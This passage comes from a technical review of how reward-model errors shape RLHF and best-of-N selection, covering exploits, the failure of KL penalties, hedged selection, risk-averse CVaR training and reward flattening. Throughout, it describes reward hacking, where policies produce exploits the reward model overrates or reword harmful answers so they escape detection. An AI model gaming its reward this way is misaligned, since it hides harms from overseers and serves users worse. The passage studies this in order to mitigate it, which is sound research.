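Using the stronger responses alone made results worse. Adding them to the policy's own responses gave the reward model twice as much data and raised the win rate by four points, but the HealthBench score did not change. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 preferred.

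Shen and colleagues' formula suggests another reason. A pair carries information only about features on which its two responses differ. Two Gemini responses will both be fluent, organised and mostly accurate, so comparing them reveals little about the value of those qualities, which the weaker policy still lacks. The reward model needs comparisons among responses that the policy might write, and these are not necessarily high-scoring responses.

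The Gemini responses did contain useful information. When GPT-4.1 used four pairs of them per prompt to refine its rubrics, the policy won 31.4% of comparisons and scored 0.3348 on HealthBench. An ordinary reward model may need more examples to extract that information. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 additional pairs, and note that others have succeeded with responses from different models by using up to 20 million samples.

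### What more data leaves unsolved

If sparse training data were the only reason errors were uneven, adding data where it was sparse should even them out. Bai and colleagues' final reward model had trained on comparisons from the latest policies, but it was still less accurate on those than on the earliest collection. Pairs of responses that were closer in quality could explain much of this difference. So could a remaining shortage of data from the latest policies, since the latest collection was half the size of the first.

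The labeler in Wolf and colleagues' experiment never tired or overlooked a flaw that it could recognise. Most methods still gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, which human labelers' difficulties can't explain. The size of the reward model probably explains part of it, since versions with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million.

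Human labels add a further problem, which *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes mathematically. If Δ is the true gap in quality between two responses, the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first are

η + βΔ

where β measures attention and η is a default preference that has nothing to do with the gap. The information in each label falls with the square of β, so a labeler who pays half as much attention provides a quarter of the information. If strong responses take more attention to compare, developers would need far more labels for them than for weak ones.

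More labels cannot correct labelers' default preference, because the labels depend only on the sum η + βΔ, where η is the default preference, β is attention and Δ is the score difference. Suppose the better response leads by one point, labelers pay half attention, and their default favours the other response by one point because it is longer. The log-odds of choosing the better response are then −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so labelers choose the worse one 62% of the time. With more such comparisons, the reward model would more reliably learn the wrong order. This could happen with two expert answers that differ in one dosage, or with two long sets of dangerous instructions of which only one would work.

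## What picking the highest score does with errors at each end

Argmax selection picks the response that the reward model scores highest. Errors among low scores usually have little effect, because the policy moves away from those responses whatever their order. Errors among the highest scores can do a lot of damage by causing bad responses to be selected, but how much depends on which responses received those scores.

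### A formula for the cost of an error

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that can be used to calculate the effects of these errors in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let q be the true quality of a response and u its proxy score, both expressed as percentiles among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, so that each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function f converts true quality into proxy score, u = f(q), and a perfect reward model has f(q) = q. The inverse, f⁻¹(u), gives the true quality of the response with proxy score u.

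Training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(u/β). All values of u were equally common before training, so afterwards their density is e^{u/β} divided by its integral from 0 to 1, which is β(e^{1/β} − 1). Averaging true quality over this density gives

average true quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^{u/β} du / (β(e^{1/β} − 1))

The KL divergence depends only on the distribution of proxy scores, so it is the same for every f. With β = 0.1, it is about 1.30 nats. At that setting, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of proxy scores, and fewer than 1% come from the bottom half. This is fairly mild optimization pressure, roughly equivalent to best-of-9 sampling.

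The table applies the formula at β = 0.1 to several patterns of error. Before training, average quality is 0.5.

| Pattern of error | Ranking accuracy | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.900 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 75% | 0.898 |
| Top half in reverse order | 75% | 0.595 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 99% | 0.890 |
| Best 1% moved to the bottom | 98% | 0.890 |
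| Worst 1% moved to the top | 98% | 0.815 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 96% | 0.806 |

Reversing the bottom half of the ranking removes almost none of the gain from training, while reversing the top half removes three-quarters of it, although ranking accuracy is the same in both cases. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that a reward model's rate of ranking errors does not by itself limit how much quality can be lost by selecting responses by score.

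Zhang and colleagues conclude that training depends on telling excellent responses from great ones. The formula supports a slightly different conclusion, because it weights responses exponentially by proxy score, not by true quality. Reversing the order of the top tenth makes the reward model get every such distinction wrong, but lowers average quality by only 0.01. Putting those responses in random order would lower it by half as much. Reversing the top half lowers quality more, because it gives the highest score to a response of median quality.

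The last three rows show each error in a swap separately. Moving the best 1% to the bottom lowers average quality by only 0.01, since responses nearly as good take their place. Moving the worst 1% to the top lowers it by 0.085. A few exploits therefore do far more harm than many mistakes in ranking responses of similar quality, and the difference grows as selection gets stronger. With β at 0.02, average quality is 0.92 when the top tenth is in reverse order but 0.59 when the best and worst 1% are swapped. As β approaches zero, the first figure approaches 0.9 and the second approaches 0.01.

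Zhang and colleagues also show that a reward model can misorder most responses and still train a policy well if it ranks the top ones correctly. If the top 40% are in the right order, even the worst arrangement of the rest lowers average quality only from 0.900 to 0.893. This condition is demanding because it requires that no response from the other 60% scores among the top 40%, which rules out exploits.

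The theorem makes strong assumptions. Responses of equal quality must receive equal scores, with no random noise, and training must reach the exact optimum of its objective, however rare the responses it has to find. Quality is also a percentile, so the worst response counts as 0 whether it is clumsy or dangerous. The table would therefore understate the harm from an exploit that did real damage.

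### Training on better rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubrics whose accuracy they had measured. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's responses to Qwen3-8B's. LMArena is a website where people compare chatbots.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Medical prompts | Finance prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
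| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great responses | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare because each rubric was refined with a single pair. Refining with the pair of great responses had improved accuracy more on strong pairs and slightly less on weak ones. Policies trained on the rubrics refined this way did better on all four sets of prompts. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are all in the direction the theorem predicts.

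In longer runs on the medical and finance prompts, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs declined much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so its biases may have inflated the win rates. Those biases can't explain all of the improvement, because scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

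These experiments don't show which errors the better rubrics removed. More precise criteria separate excellent responses from great ones, but they are also harder for a poor response to satisfy. According to the formula, preventing exploits would be the more valuable effect, and a late decline would be expected if exploits had become rarer.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

The same asymmetry appears when a reward model can only accept or reject an answer. Drawing more samples makes up for correct answers it rejects, but not for wrong answers it accepts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) calculates the accuracy of best-of-N with such a model. As N grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one answer is accepted, so accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. If the reward model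 rejects 90% of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, best-of-64 picks a correct answer 98% of the time. If it instead accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy can't rise above 91%, however large N is.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) comes to a different conclusion for reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common training algorithm. In its mathematical model, whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Both kinds of error count equally, and accuracy eventually reaches 100% as long as the difference is positive. Both reward models in the example would reach 100%, with differences of 0.1 and 0.9, though the first would take longer.

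The disagreement arises because the model assumes only two outcomes, good and bad, so a policy cannot learn to produce the particular wrong answers that the reward model accepts. Real policies can learn this, as did the one that stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution".

### Errors that are harmless or helpful during training

Zhang's theorem describes where training ends up if it runs to completion. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead study how a policy gets there. They analyse policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. A policy's probabilities come from numbers called logits, one for each response, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where the responses share no features, the logit of response y changes at the rate

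π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its proxy score and V the policy's average proxy score. A response that scores below average loses ground, and since the average only rises during training, it goes on losing ground. Its exact score hardly matters.

The seven responses in the table have an average proxy score of 5.1. Responses E, F and G all score below that, so putting F and G in the wrong order is what Shang and colleagues call a benign error. The errors on C, the exploit, and D, the missed harm, are harmful. D's score of 6 is too low for it to win in the end, but it is above average, so D gains probability at first and can slow the policy's progress towards better responses.

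The false alarm, E, may even help. Its true quality is 7, above average but below the best. If the starting policy wrote responses like E much more often than responses like A, an accurate score would move it toward E first. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near such a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, because almost all its samples are then alike and provide little to learn from. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a more common mediocre one had 0.8, and the rest had −1. The policy settled on the mediocre response and stalled, but when the researchers changed that response's score to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

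A similar effect appeared in a language model trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, a model given half credit for each sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both if it received credit only for following both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both ways of giving credit tended to work.

Errors on the best response are the exception. If it scores below average, the policy moves away from the response it should learn. Under Zhang's formula, the harm from this was only 0.01 because other responses were nearly as good. When only one kind of response solves the problem, scoring it too low can do as much harm as an exploit.

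Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on responses the starting policy rarely produces have almost no effect early in training. Rare exploits can still matter later, because this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues. Best-of-N has no such delay, since it picks an exploit the first time one appears among the samples.

To test whether the theory is useful, the researchers modified ranking accuracy to ignore a mistake if the wrongly preferred response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model to measure true quality. The new measure usually predicted which reward models would produce the best policies better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the measure must miss most of what makes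 a reward model good for training.

Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a policy's usual responses all receive similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. A reward model that ranks strong responses correctly but gives them similar scores could therefore be less useful for training than a less accurate one that spreads the scores out.

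### Selection moves towards the largest errors

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, which allows a formula with fewer assumptions than Zhang's. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true quality of responses at percentile u of the proxy score. Then

average true quality of best-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Responses of equal quality can now receive different scores, and true quality can have any distribution. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of proxy scores. Errors confined to that top 1% do little harm until N approaches 100. If the proxy swaps the best and worst 1%, for example, average quality is 0.81 at N = 9 but 0.36 at N = 100.

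Drawing more samples can make the result worse only if Q falls over some part of the proxy score range as the score rises. Gui and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that each proxy score equals true quality plus a random error and that true quality has an upper limit. As before, normally distributed noise with constant variance causes no decline, and best-of-N approaches the best possible quality. If errors are often extreme, best-of-N eventually does no better than picking at random as N grows, because the top score then comes almost entirely from one very large error.

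When errors are normally distributed but larger at some levels of quality than at others, the selected responses converge on the level with the largest errors as N grows. Gui and colleagues simulated six settings in which errors grow with quality and six in which they shrink. When errors were largest for the best responses, quality kept rising up to the largest N they tried, 512. When errors were largest for the worst responses, quality eventually declined in four of the six settings, and in the most extreme case it ended below random choice. One reward model that failed this way had a ranking accuracy of 83%. The turnover that Yano and colleagues calculate for right and wrong answers is the same effect with two levels of quality.

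Whether it is safe to pick the highest-scoring response depends partly on where the reward model's errors are largest, which is disputed. If its scores are noisiest among bad responses, picking the highest score is dangerous, because some bad responses will score highest of all even though most score low. Noise among excellent responses is relatively safe, because it only affects which excellent response wins.

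Real declines seem to be uncommon at moderate N. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. Declines linked to the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, samples of 32 can't reveal much about exploits that make up less than about 3% of responses.

In a second test, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, no reward model showed a clear decline when it received both the question and the answer. When a Tulu reward model received only the answers to competition problems, it did best at N = 4 instead of 64, and by N = 256 accuracy had fallen six percentage points from its peak. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the question. The unfamiliar format therefore probably caused the decline, which fits the view that errors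 depend on the training data.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy away from exploits by discouraging responses that used to be rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if proxy scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

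Suppose, for example, that the starting policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy could produce responses scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise stay the same. Its average score would rise by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the starting policy. If it instead produced scores above one million in one case out of 100,000, the average would still rise by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The average score could be raised by any amount this way, while almost all of the policy's responses stayed as good or bad as before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

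Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random sequences of tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring sequences but found none that would make a KL penalty ineffective. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02.

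The positive result requires errors that are both light-tailed and independent of quality, and light-tailed scores suggest only the first. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, and they offer this as the likely reason Gao and colleagues saw quality decline. For instance, if a reward model made large, light-tailed errors only on middling responses, selecting ever-higher scores would yield only middling responses. Bounded scores, such as those from a rubric, can't be heavy-tailed, yet every error in the first table, including the exploits, involves bounded scores.

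### Hedging against errors at the top

Several methods limit the damage from exploits by selecting less aggressively. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. One method, soft best-of-N, draws one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy score. A high λ reproduces ordinary best-of-N, and at λ = 0 the scores have no effect. Another method, best-of-Poisson, varies the number of samples at random and closely approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty without any training.

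Khalaf and colleagues choose the settings with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores and finds the point where more selection stops improving true quality. In one experiment, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, the best setting of soft best-of-N gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N at roughly 50 samples or more.

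They also state that true quality can have at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the best setting easy to find. This claim is too strong, because if the top tenth of proxy scores went to good responses, the top thousandth to bad ones and the top millionth to good ones again, true quality would rise, fall and rise again. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker claim that best-of-N has no more turning points than Q. They use held-out data with true scores to set a maximum N for each task, and find that this works about as well as a form of soft best-of-N.

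Another option is to weight responses in direct proportion to their scores instead of exponentially. In the example with the best and worst 1% swapped, exploits would then make up only 2% of the trained policy's responses, compared with 9.5% under exponential weighting at β = 0.1. However, with a perfect reward model, average quality would reach only 0.667, compared with 0.900 under exponential weighting. By the same calculation, proportional weighting gives higher average quality only once exploits make up almost 4% of responses.

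*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the weighting for each prompt, moving towards proportional weights when many responses score close to the maximum and towards exponential weights when high scores are rare. The paper calls the first case heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues use that term differently. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 samples, ordinary best-of-N eventually declined and proportional weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher quality than proportional weighting without the decline.

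Unlike HedgeTune, Best-of-Tails needs no true scores, so it is easier to use. But when many responses score near the maximum, it can't tell from the proxy scores alone whether the reward model is easy to exploit or the question is easy and most answers are right. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate of the tail is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples.

Developers can also screen out harmful responses with a separate safety model before picking the highest score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this method can still select harmful responses that the safety model misses. A harmful response needs only a safety score above the threshold, not one of the highest, to pass the filter, and the reward model may then rank it first. If 1% of the policy's outputs are harmful responses that pass the filter and outscore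 every safe response, best-of-500 picks one of them 99% of the time. This can happen even when both models have very small average errors.

Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting how far selection moves from the filtered responses also limits this effect. They measure that distance with C, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's responses. If 1% of the responses that pass the filter are harmful and C is at most 2, selection can raise the harmful share to no more than 11%, however many samples it uses. The limit does not remove the harmful responses that passed the filter.

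## What weighting the worst outcomes does with errors at each end

Lower-tail weighting trains a policy on its worst outcomes, so raising scores that are already good does not improve the training objective. This removes much of the incentive to exploit the reward model. But training then depends on a small group of low-scoring responses, and it goes wrong if the reward model puts the wrong responses in that group.

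### A policy with 100 outcomes

Suppose a policy has 100 equally likely outcomes. Ninety are worth +1 and ten are harms worth −10, so the mean is −0.1. CVaR at α = 0.1 averages the worst ten outcomes, which gives −10.

If 90 of 100 outcomes have a true reward of +1 and the other ten are harms with a true reward of −10, the mean is −0.1. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level, which is the average of the ten lowest rewards, is −10. When the reward model wrongly scores five of the harms +1, the estimated mean is 0.45, which is 0.55 too high. The ten lowest scores are then five of −10 and five of +1, so the estimated CVaR is −4.5, which is 5.5 too high, or ten times the error in the mean.

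Errors at the top have the opposite effect. If the reward model detects all ten harms but scores five of the good outcomes 20 points too high, the estimated mean rises by one point and CVaR stays at −10.

An inflated score for a harmful outcome does affect CVaR, because it takes the harm out of the tail. Once the harm is out, further inflation makes no difference to CVaR. Scoring the five missed harms +21 instead of +1 would raise the estimated mean from 0.45 to 1.45 but leave the estimated CVaR at −4.5.

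### Where the factor of 1/α comes from

An equivalent definition of CVaR, which Ni and Lai (2026) use in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, explains the factor of ten:

CVaR_α(Z) = minimum of E[qZ], with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1

Here q is a weight on each outcome, and the minimum is reached by putting as much weight as allowed on the worst ones. With α at 0.1 and 100 equally likely outcomes, the worst ten have a weight of 10 each and the other 90 have none. The error in CVaR can therefore be up to 1/α times the average size of the errors in the scores, but it reaches that limit only when the errors are concentrated in the tail. If every score is half a point too high, the mean and CVaR are both half a point too high.

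Ni and Lai give a simple case in which the full factor applies. An outcome is worth 0 with probability p, where p ≤ α, and 1 otherwise, so CVaR is 1 − p/α. With α at 5% and p at 2%, CVaR is 0.6. If a reward model misses half of the bad outcomes, the estimate of p falls to 1% and the estimated CVaR rises to 0.8. That is an error of 0.2, twenty times the error of 0.01 in the mean.

Random noise averages out in the mean, but it distorts the tail because responses with negative errors collect at the bottom of the score range, the reverse of the winner's curse. Suppose again that true quality and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest-scoring tenth of responses score 2.5 points below average, but their true quality is only 1.2 points below average. The tenth with the lowest true quality are 1.8 points below average in quality, and only 47% of them are in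 the lowest-scoring tenth.

### False alarms in the tail

Suppose the reward model correctly scores all ten harmful outcomes −10 but also gives five good outcomes −10. CVaR doesn't change, because the ten lowest scores are still −10. But 15 outcomes now tie for the ten places in the tail, so about a third of the tail consists of good outcomes, which training will suppress.

The problem grows as the policy improves. If the policy stops producing harms but keeps producing the false alarms, its true CVaR is 1 but its estimated CVaR is −4.5, the same as for a policy with ten harms, five of them missed. The policy can then raise the estimate only by suppressing good responses. If a reward model penalised the names of groups in whole replies, as Christian and colleagues found with single words, a policy that no longer produced harms would learn to avoid mentioning gay people.

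### Trading detected harms for missed ones

A policy can raise its estimated CVaR by replacing detected harms with good responses or with harms that the reward model misses. In the example with five of each kind of harm, either change raises the estimate from −4.5 to 1. Switching to good responses would also raise the true CVaR from −10 to −4.5, but switching to missed harms would leave it at −10. Since both changes score equally under the objective, the result depends on which is easier to learn. Rewording a harmful answer in a polite or technical tone may be a smaller change than learning to refuse.

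Training can also help without finding better responses. If it removes the five detected harms and spreads their probability evenly over the other 95 outcomes, the true CVaR improves to −4.8. About 5% of responses are still harmful, but training can't correct them because every remaining outcome scores +1.

The mean has the same weakness, but lower-tail weighting rewards a policy more for hiding harms. The table compares four invented policies, again with 100 outcomes each and α at 0.1. All harms and exploits have a true value of −10, and missed harms score +1.

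| Policy | True mean | Estimated mean | True CVaR | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 good outcomes worth 1.3, two detected harms | 1.07 | 1.07 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 90 good outcomes worth 1, ten missed harms | −0.10 | 1.00 | −10 | 1.00 |
| 100 good outcomes worth 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 95 good outcomes worth 1, five exploits scored 21 | 0.45 | 2.00 | −4.5 | 1.00 |

A developer who maximises the estimated mean picks a policy with two detected harms over one with ten missed harms, but also picks a policy with five exploits over a harmless one. Maximising estimated CVaR reverses both choices. Lower-tail weighting is therefore safer against exploits with extreme scores, but more dangerous when a policy can make its harms look ordinary.

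### Experiments with risk-averse training

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) compared lower-tail training with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks: completing film reviews positively, continuing Wikipedia comments without toxic language, and continuing web text without toxic language. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

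α was 40% for the reviews and 20% for the Wikipedia comments. Training began with whole batches of 128 responses and gradually discarded the highest-scoring ones. It reached the lowest-scoring 52 or 26 responses only in the last 5% of training, because the policy also needs to learn from successful responses.

The policy then learned from this group through an ordinary algorithm, which raises the probability of responses that score better than expected for their prompts. The order of scores within the tail therefore matters. If the reward model misorders two bad responses, like F and G in the table of seven responses, the policy could learn to prefer the worse one.

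The table gives average scores on the most difficult prompts. Higher is better.

| Task | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on Wikipedia comments and web text are much larger than the variation between three training runs, but the gain on reviews with GPT-2 is not. The GPT-J result comes from a single run.

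All these scores come from the classifiers that supplied the reward in training, so a classifier that missed a toxic phrase in training would miss it again in the test. Chaudhary and colleagues used separate measures for the text's fluency and variety, but not for its toxicity. In one example, the prompt calls an article "crap". The ordinary policy continued with an insult and scored −2.49, while the risk-averse policy wrote a barely coherent remark about podcasts and scored +1.36.

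"Difficult" prompts here are ones that were themselves very negative or toxic. The table therefore shows average performance on these prompts, which may differ from performance on the worst responses.

Risk-averse training also raised the average score over all web-text prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58. This is surprising because ordinary training directly optimizes that average. The risk-averse policy may have moved further from its starting model, or ordinary training may have ended before reaching its best result. Either would also explain some of the improvement on difficult prompts.

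In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is. Most of their experiments used a model with 70 million parameters. For comparison, they used the method of Chaudhary and colleagues to train separate policies at fixed levels of α. The main experiments did not include ordinary reinforcement learning, but training at α = 0.9 is close to it because it discards only the best tenth of outcomes. The table compares policies trained at α = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Higher scores are better, and the three tasks use different scales.

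| Task | CVaR at 0.2, trained at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.2, trained at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.8, trained at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.8, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on a narrow tail greatly improved the worst outcomes by this measure, and it lowered the broader average only on film reviews. The policy with adjustable α did about as well as separate policies trained for each level.

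The scores again come from the models used in training. As an independent check, Liu and colleagues had a Gemma model rate the safety of responses. Its ratings broadly confirmed their ranking of the methods it was given, but they did not use it to compare the policies trained at 0.1 and 0.9. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may be reward hacking. As a better test, they suggest that people rate several responses to each prompt and average the ratings of the worst.

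### Corrupted comparisons

Errors can also enter through the comparisons that train the reward model. Ni and Lai analyse a learner that picks a policy, receives one comparison between its output and a fixed reference, updates its estimate of the reward, and repeats this K times. An adversary may reverse up to C of the labels. Regret is the total amount by which the true CVaR of the chosen policies falls short of the best possible. Apart from smaller terms and logarithmic factors, Ni and Lai prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than

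(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features in the reward model and κ measures how strongly labels respond to small differences in quality. The part with K comes from ordinary randomness in the labels, and the part with C from the reversed ones. Lowering α from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the limit on the cost of ordinary randomness by 10 and the limit on the cost of reversed labels by 100. The actual costs may be lower, since the formula is only an upper bound.

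Their algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when earlier data barely covered its features, because a wrong label has the most influence there. They tested it in a simulation with nine possible policies, 6,000 comparisons, 20 reversed labels and α set to 0.2. Its regret was about half that of a version that allowed for corrupted labels but weighted all comparisons equally.

The simulation measured regret against the true reward, an independent standard. But it had no learner that maximised the mean, so it can't show whether reversed labels do more damage in practice under CVaR than under the mean. A learner that ignored the corruption sometimes had even lower regret, although its range of plausible rewards stopped including the true one when many labels were wrong.

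### Training that looks for low-scoring responses

Lower-tail training can suppress a rare harm only if the policy produces it during training, which happens less and less as the policy improves. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, addressed this by training a second language model to produce low-scoring responses. It aims to produce each response y with a probability proportional to

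π(y) · exp(−βr(y))

where π(y) is the policy's own probability, r(y) the proxy score, and β the strength of the preference for low scores. The policy then learns to avoid these responses, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps its average reward high.

The formula is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, except that a larger β now means stronger selection. Errors at the bottom of the range therefore matter as much as exploits do in ordinary training. If an acceptable response has the lowest score, the second model will learn to produce it and the policy will learn to avoid it. The second model doesn't learn to produce harmful responses that the reward model missed, because their scores aren't low.

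Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on the prompt "This man is a", with at most two tokens of output. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, but they defined bad responses with an independent, though narrow, list of mostly swear words. With so few possible responses, they could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly. Under ordinary training, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off, while the new method brought it much lower with almost the same average reward.

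Zhao and colleagues also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. They counted a response as bad if its score from the training reward model was below a threshold. They set the thresholds low to avoid counting irrelevant or nonsensical responses as bad, and acknowledge that this missed some undesirable responses. The new method offered a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad responses than ordinary training did. It also outperformed a version of ordinary training that penalised low scores more heavily.

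### Flattening high scores

Developers can also keep ordinary reinforcement learning but reduce the reward for very high scores. Bai and colleagues' suggestion to penalise bad behaviour more heavily points in this direction, though they did not test it. Wang and colleagues replace the score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response that is good enough, and σ, the sigmoid function, gives the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer the new response to it. Well below the reference, the reward falls by about one point for each point of score. Above the reference, it levels off at zero.

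*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself as the reward, so the reward is always between 0 and 1. The table shows how the reward changes under each method when the reference score is 0.

| Change in proxy score | Raw score | Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | Sigmoid (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 21 (inflated good outcome) | +20 | +0.31 | +0.27 |
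| From 1 to −10 (detected harm) | −11 | −9.7 | −0.73 |
| From −5 to −10 (more severe harm) | −5 | −5.0 | −0.007 |

With raw scores, one inflated outcome outweighs a detected harm. It takes three with the sigmoid and 31 with the log-sigmoid, and no number is enough under CVaR as long as harms fill the tail. The sigmoid also flattens the low end of the score range, so a policy gains almost nothing by making a severe harm less severe. None of the methods helps with missed harms, because a harm that scores +1 gets the same reward as a good outcome.

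Flattening is most useful when an exploit has an extreme score. In the table of seven responses, a policy trained on raw scores with β = 1 produces the exploit, C, 49% of the time. Using the log-sigmoid with B's score as the reference lowers this to 39%. If C had scored 19 instead of 9, the policy would produce it almost every time with raw scores and 51% of the time with the log-sigmoid. But neither transformation changes the order of responses to the same prompt, so best-of-N with a single reward model would still pick C.

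Flattening also changes how rewards for several goals combine. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two goals with one that beats it 99% of the time on one goal and 45% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so high helpfulness can offset harmfulness. With log-sigmoid rewards and a penalty coefficient of 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

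Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores as the reference for helpfulness and a plain refusal as the reference for harmlessness. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human preference data and with a PaLM 2 model that had no such training. Policies trained on transformed rewards did better than those trained on raw scores under both evaluators at every KL divergence tested. At similar divergence, they produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. They also wrote fewer unnecessary lists and told users to consult a professional less often. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than raw scores did, as expected if the zero point is arbitrary.

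Fu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which supplied no rewards in training, to compare each trained policy with the starting model. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1%, compared with 47.6% for the log-sigmoid and 70.8% for the sigmoid. A collapse to 0.1% suggests very unstable training, and a stronger KL penalty also reduced the collapse. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which doesn't need a separate network to predict rewards, so part of the sigmoid's benefit probably comes from stabilizing those predictions.

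Fu and colleagues also describe low scores as safer to optimise than high ones, because the proxy score and the win rate rise together early in training and diverge later. This evidence concerns the policy's typical score at each stage, and doesn't show that the reward model correctly identifies the worst responses.

### Comparing the two under the same reward errors

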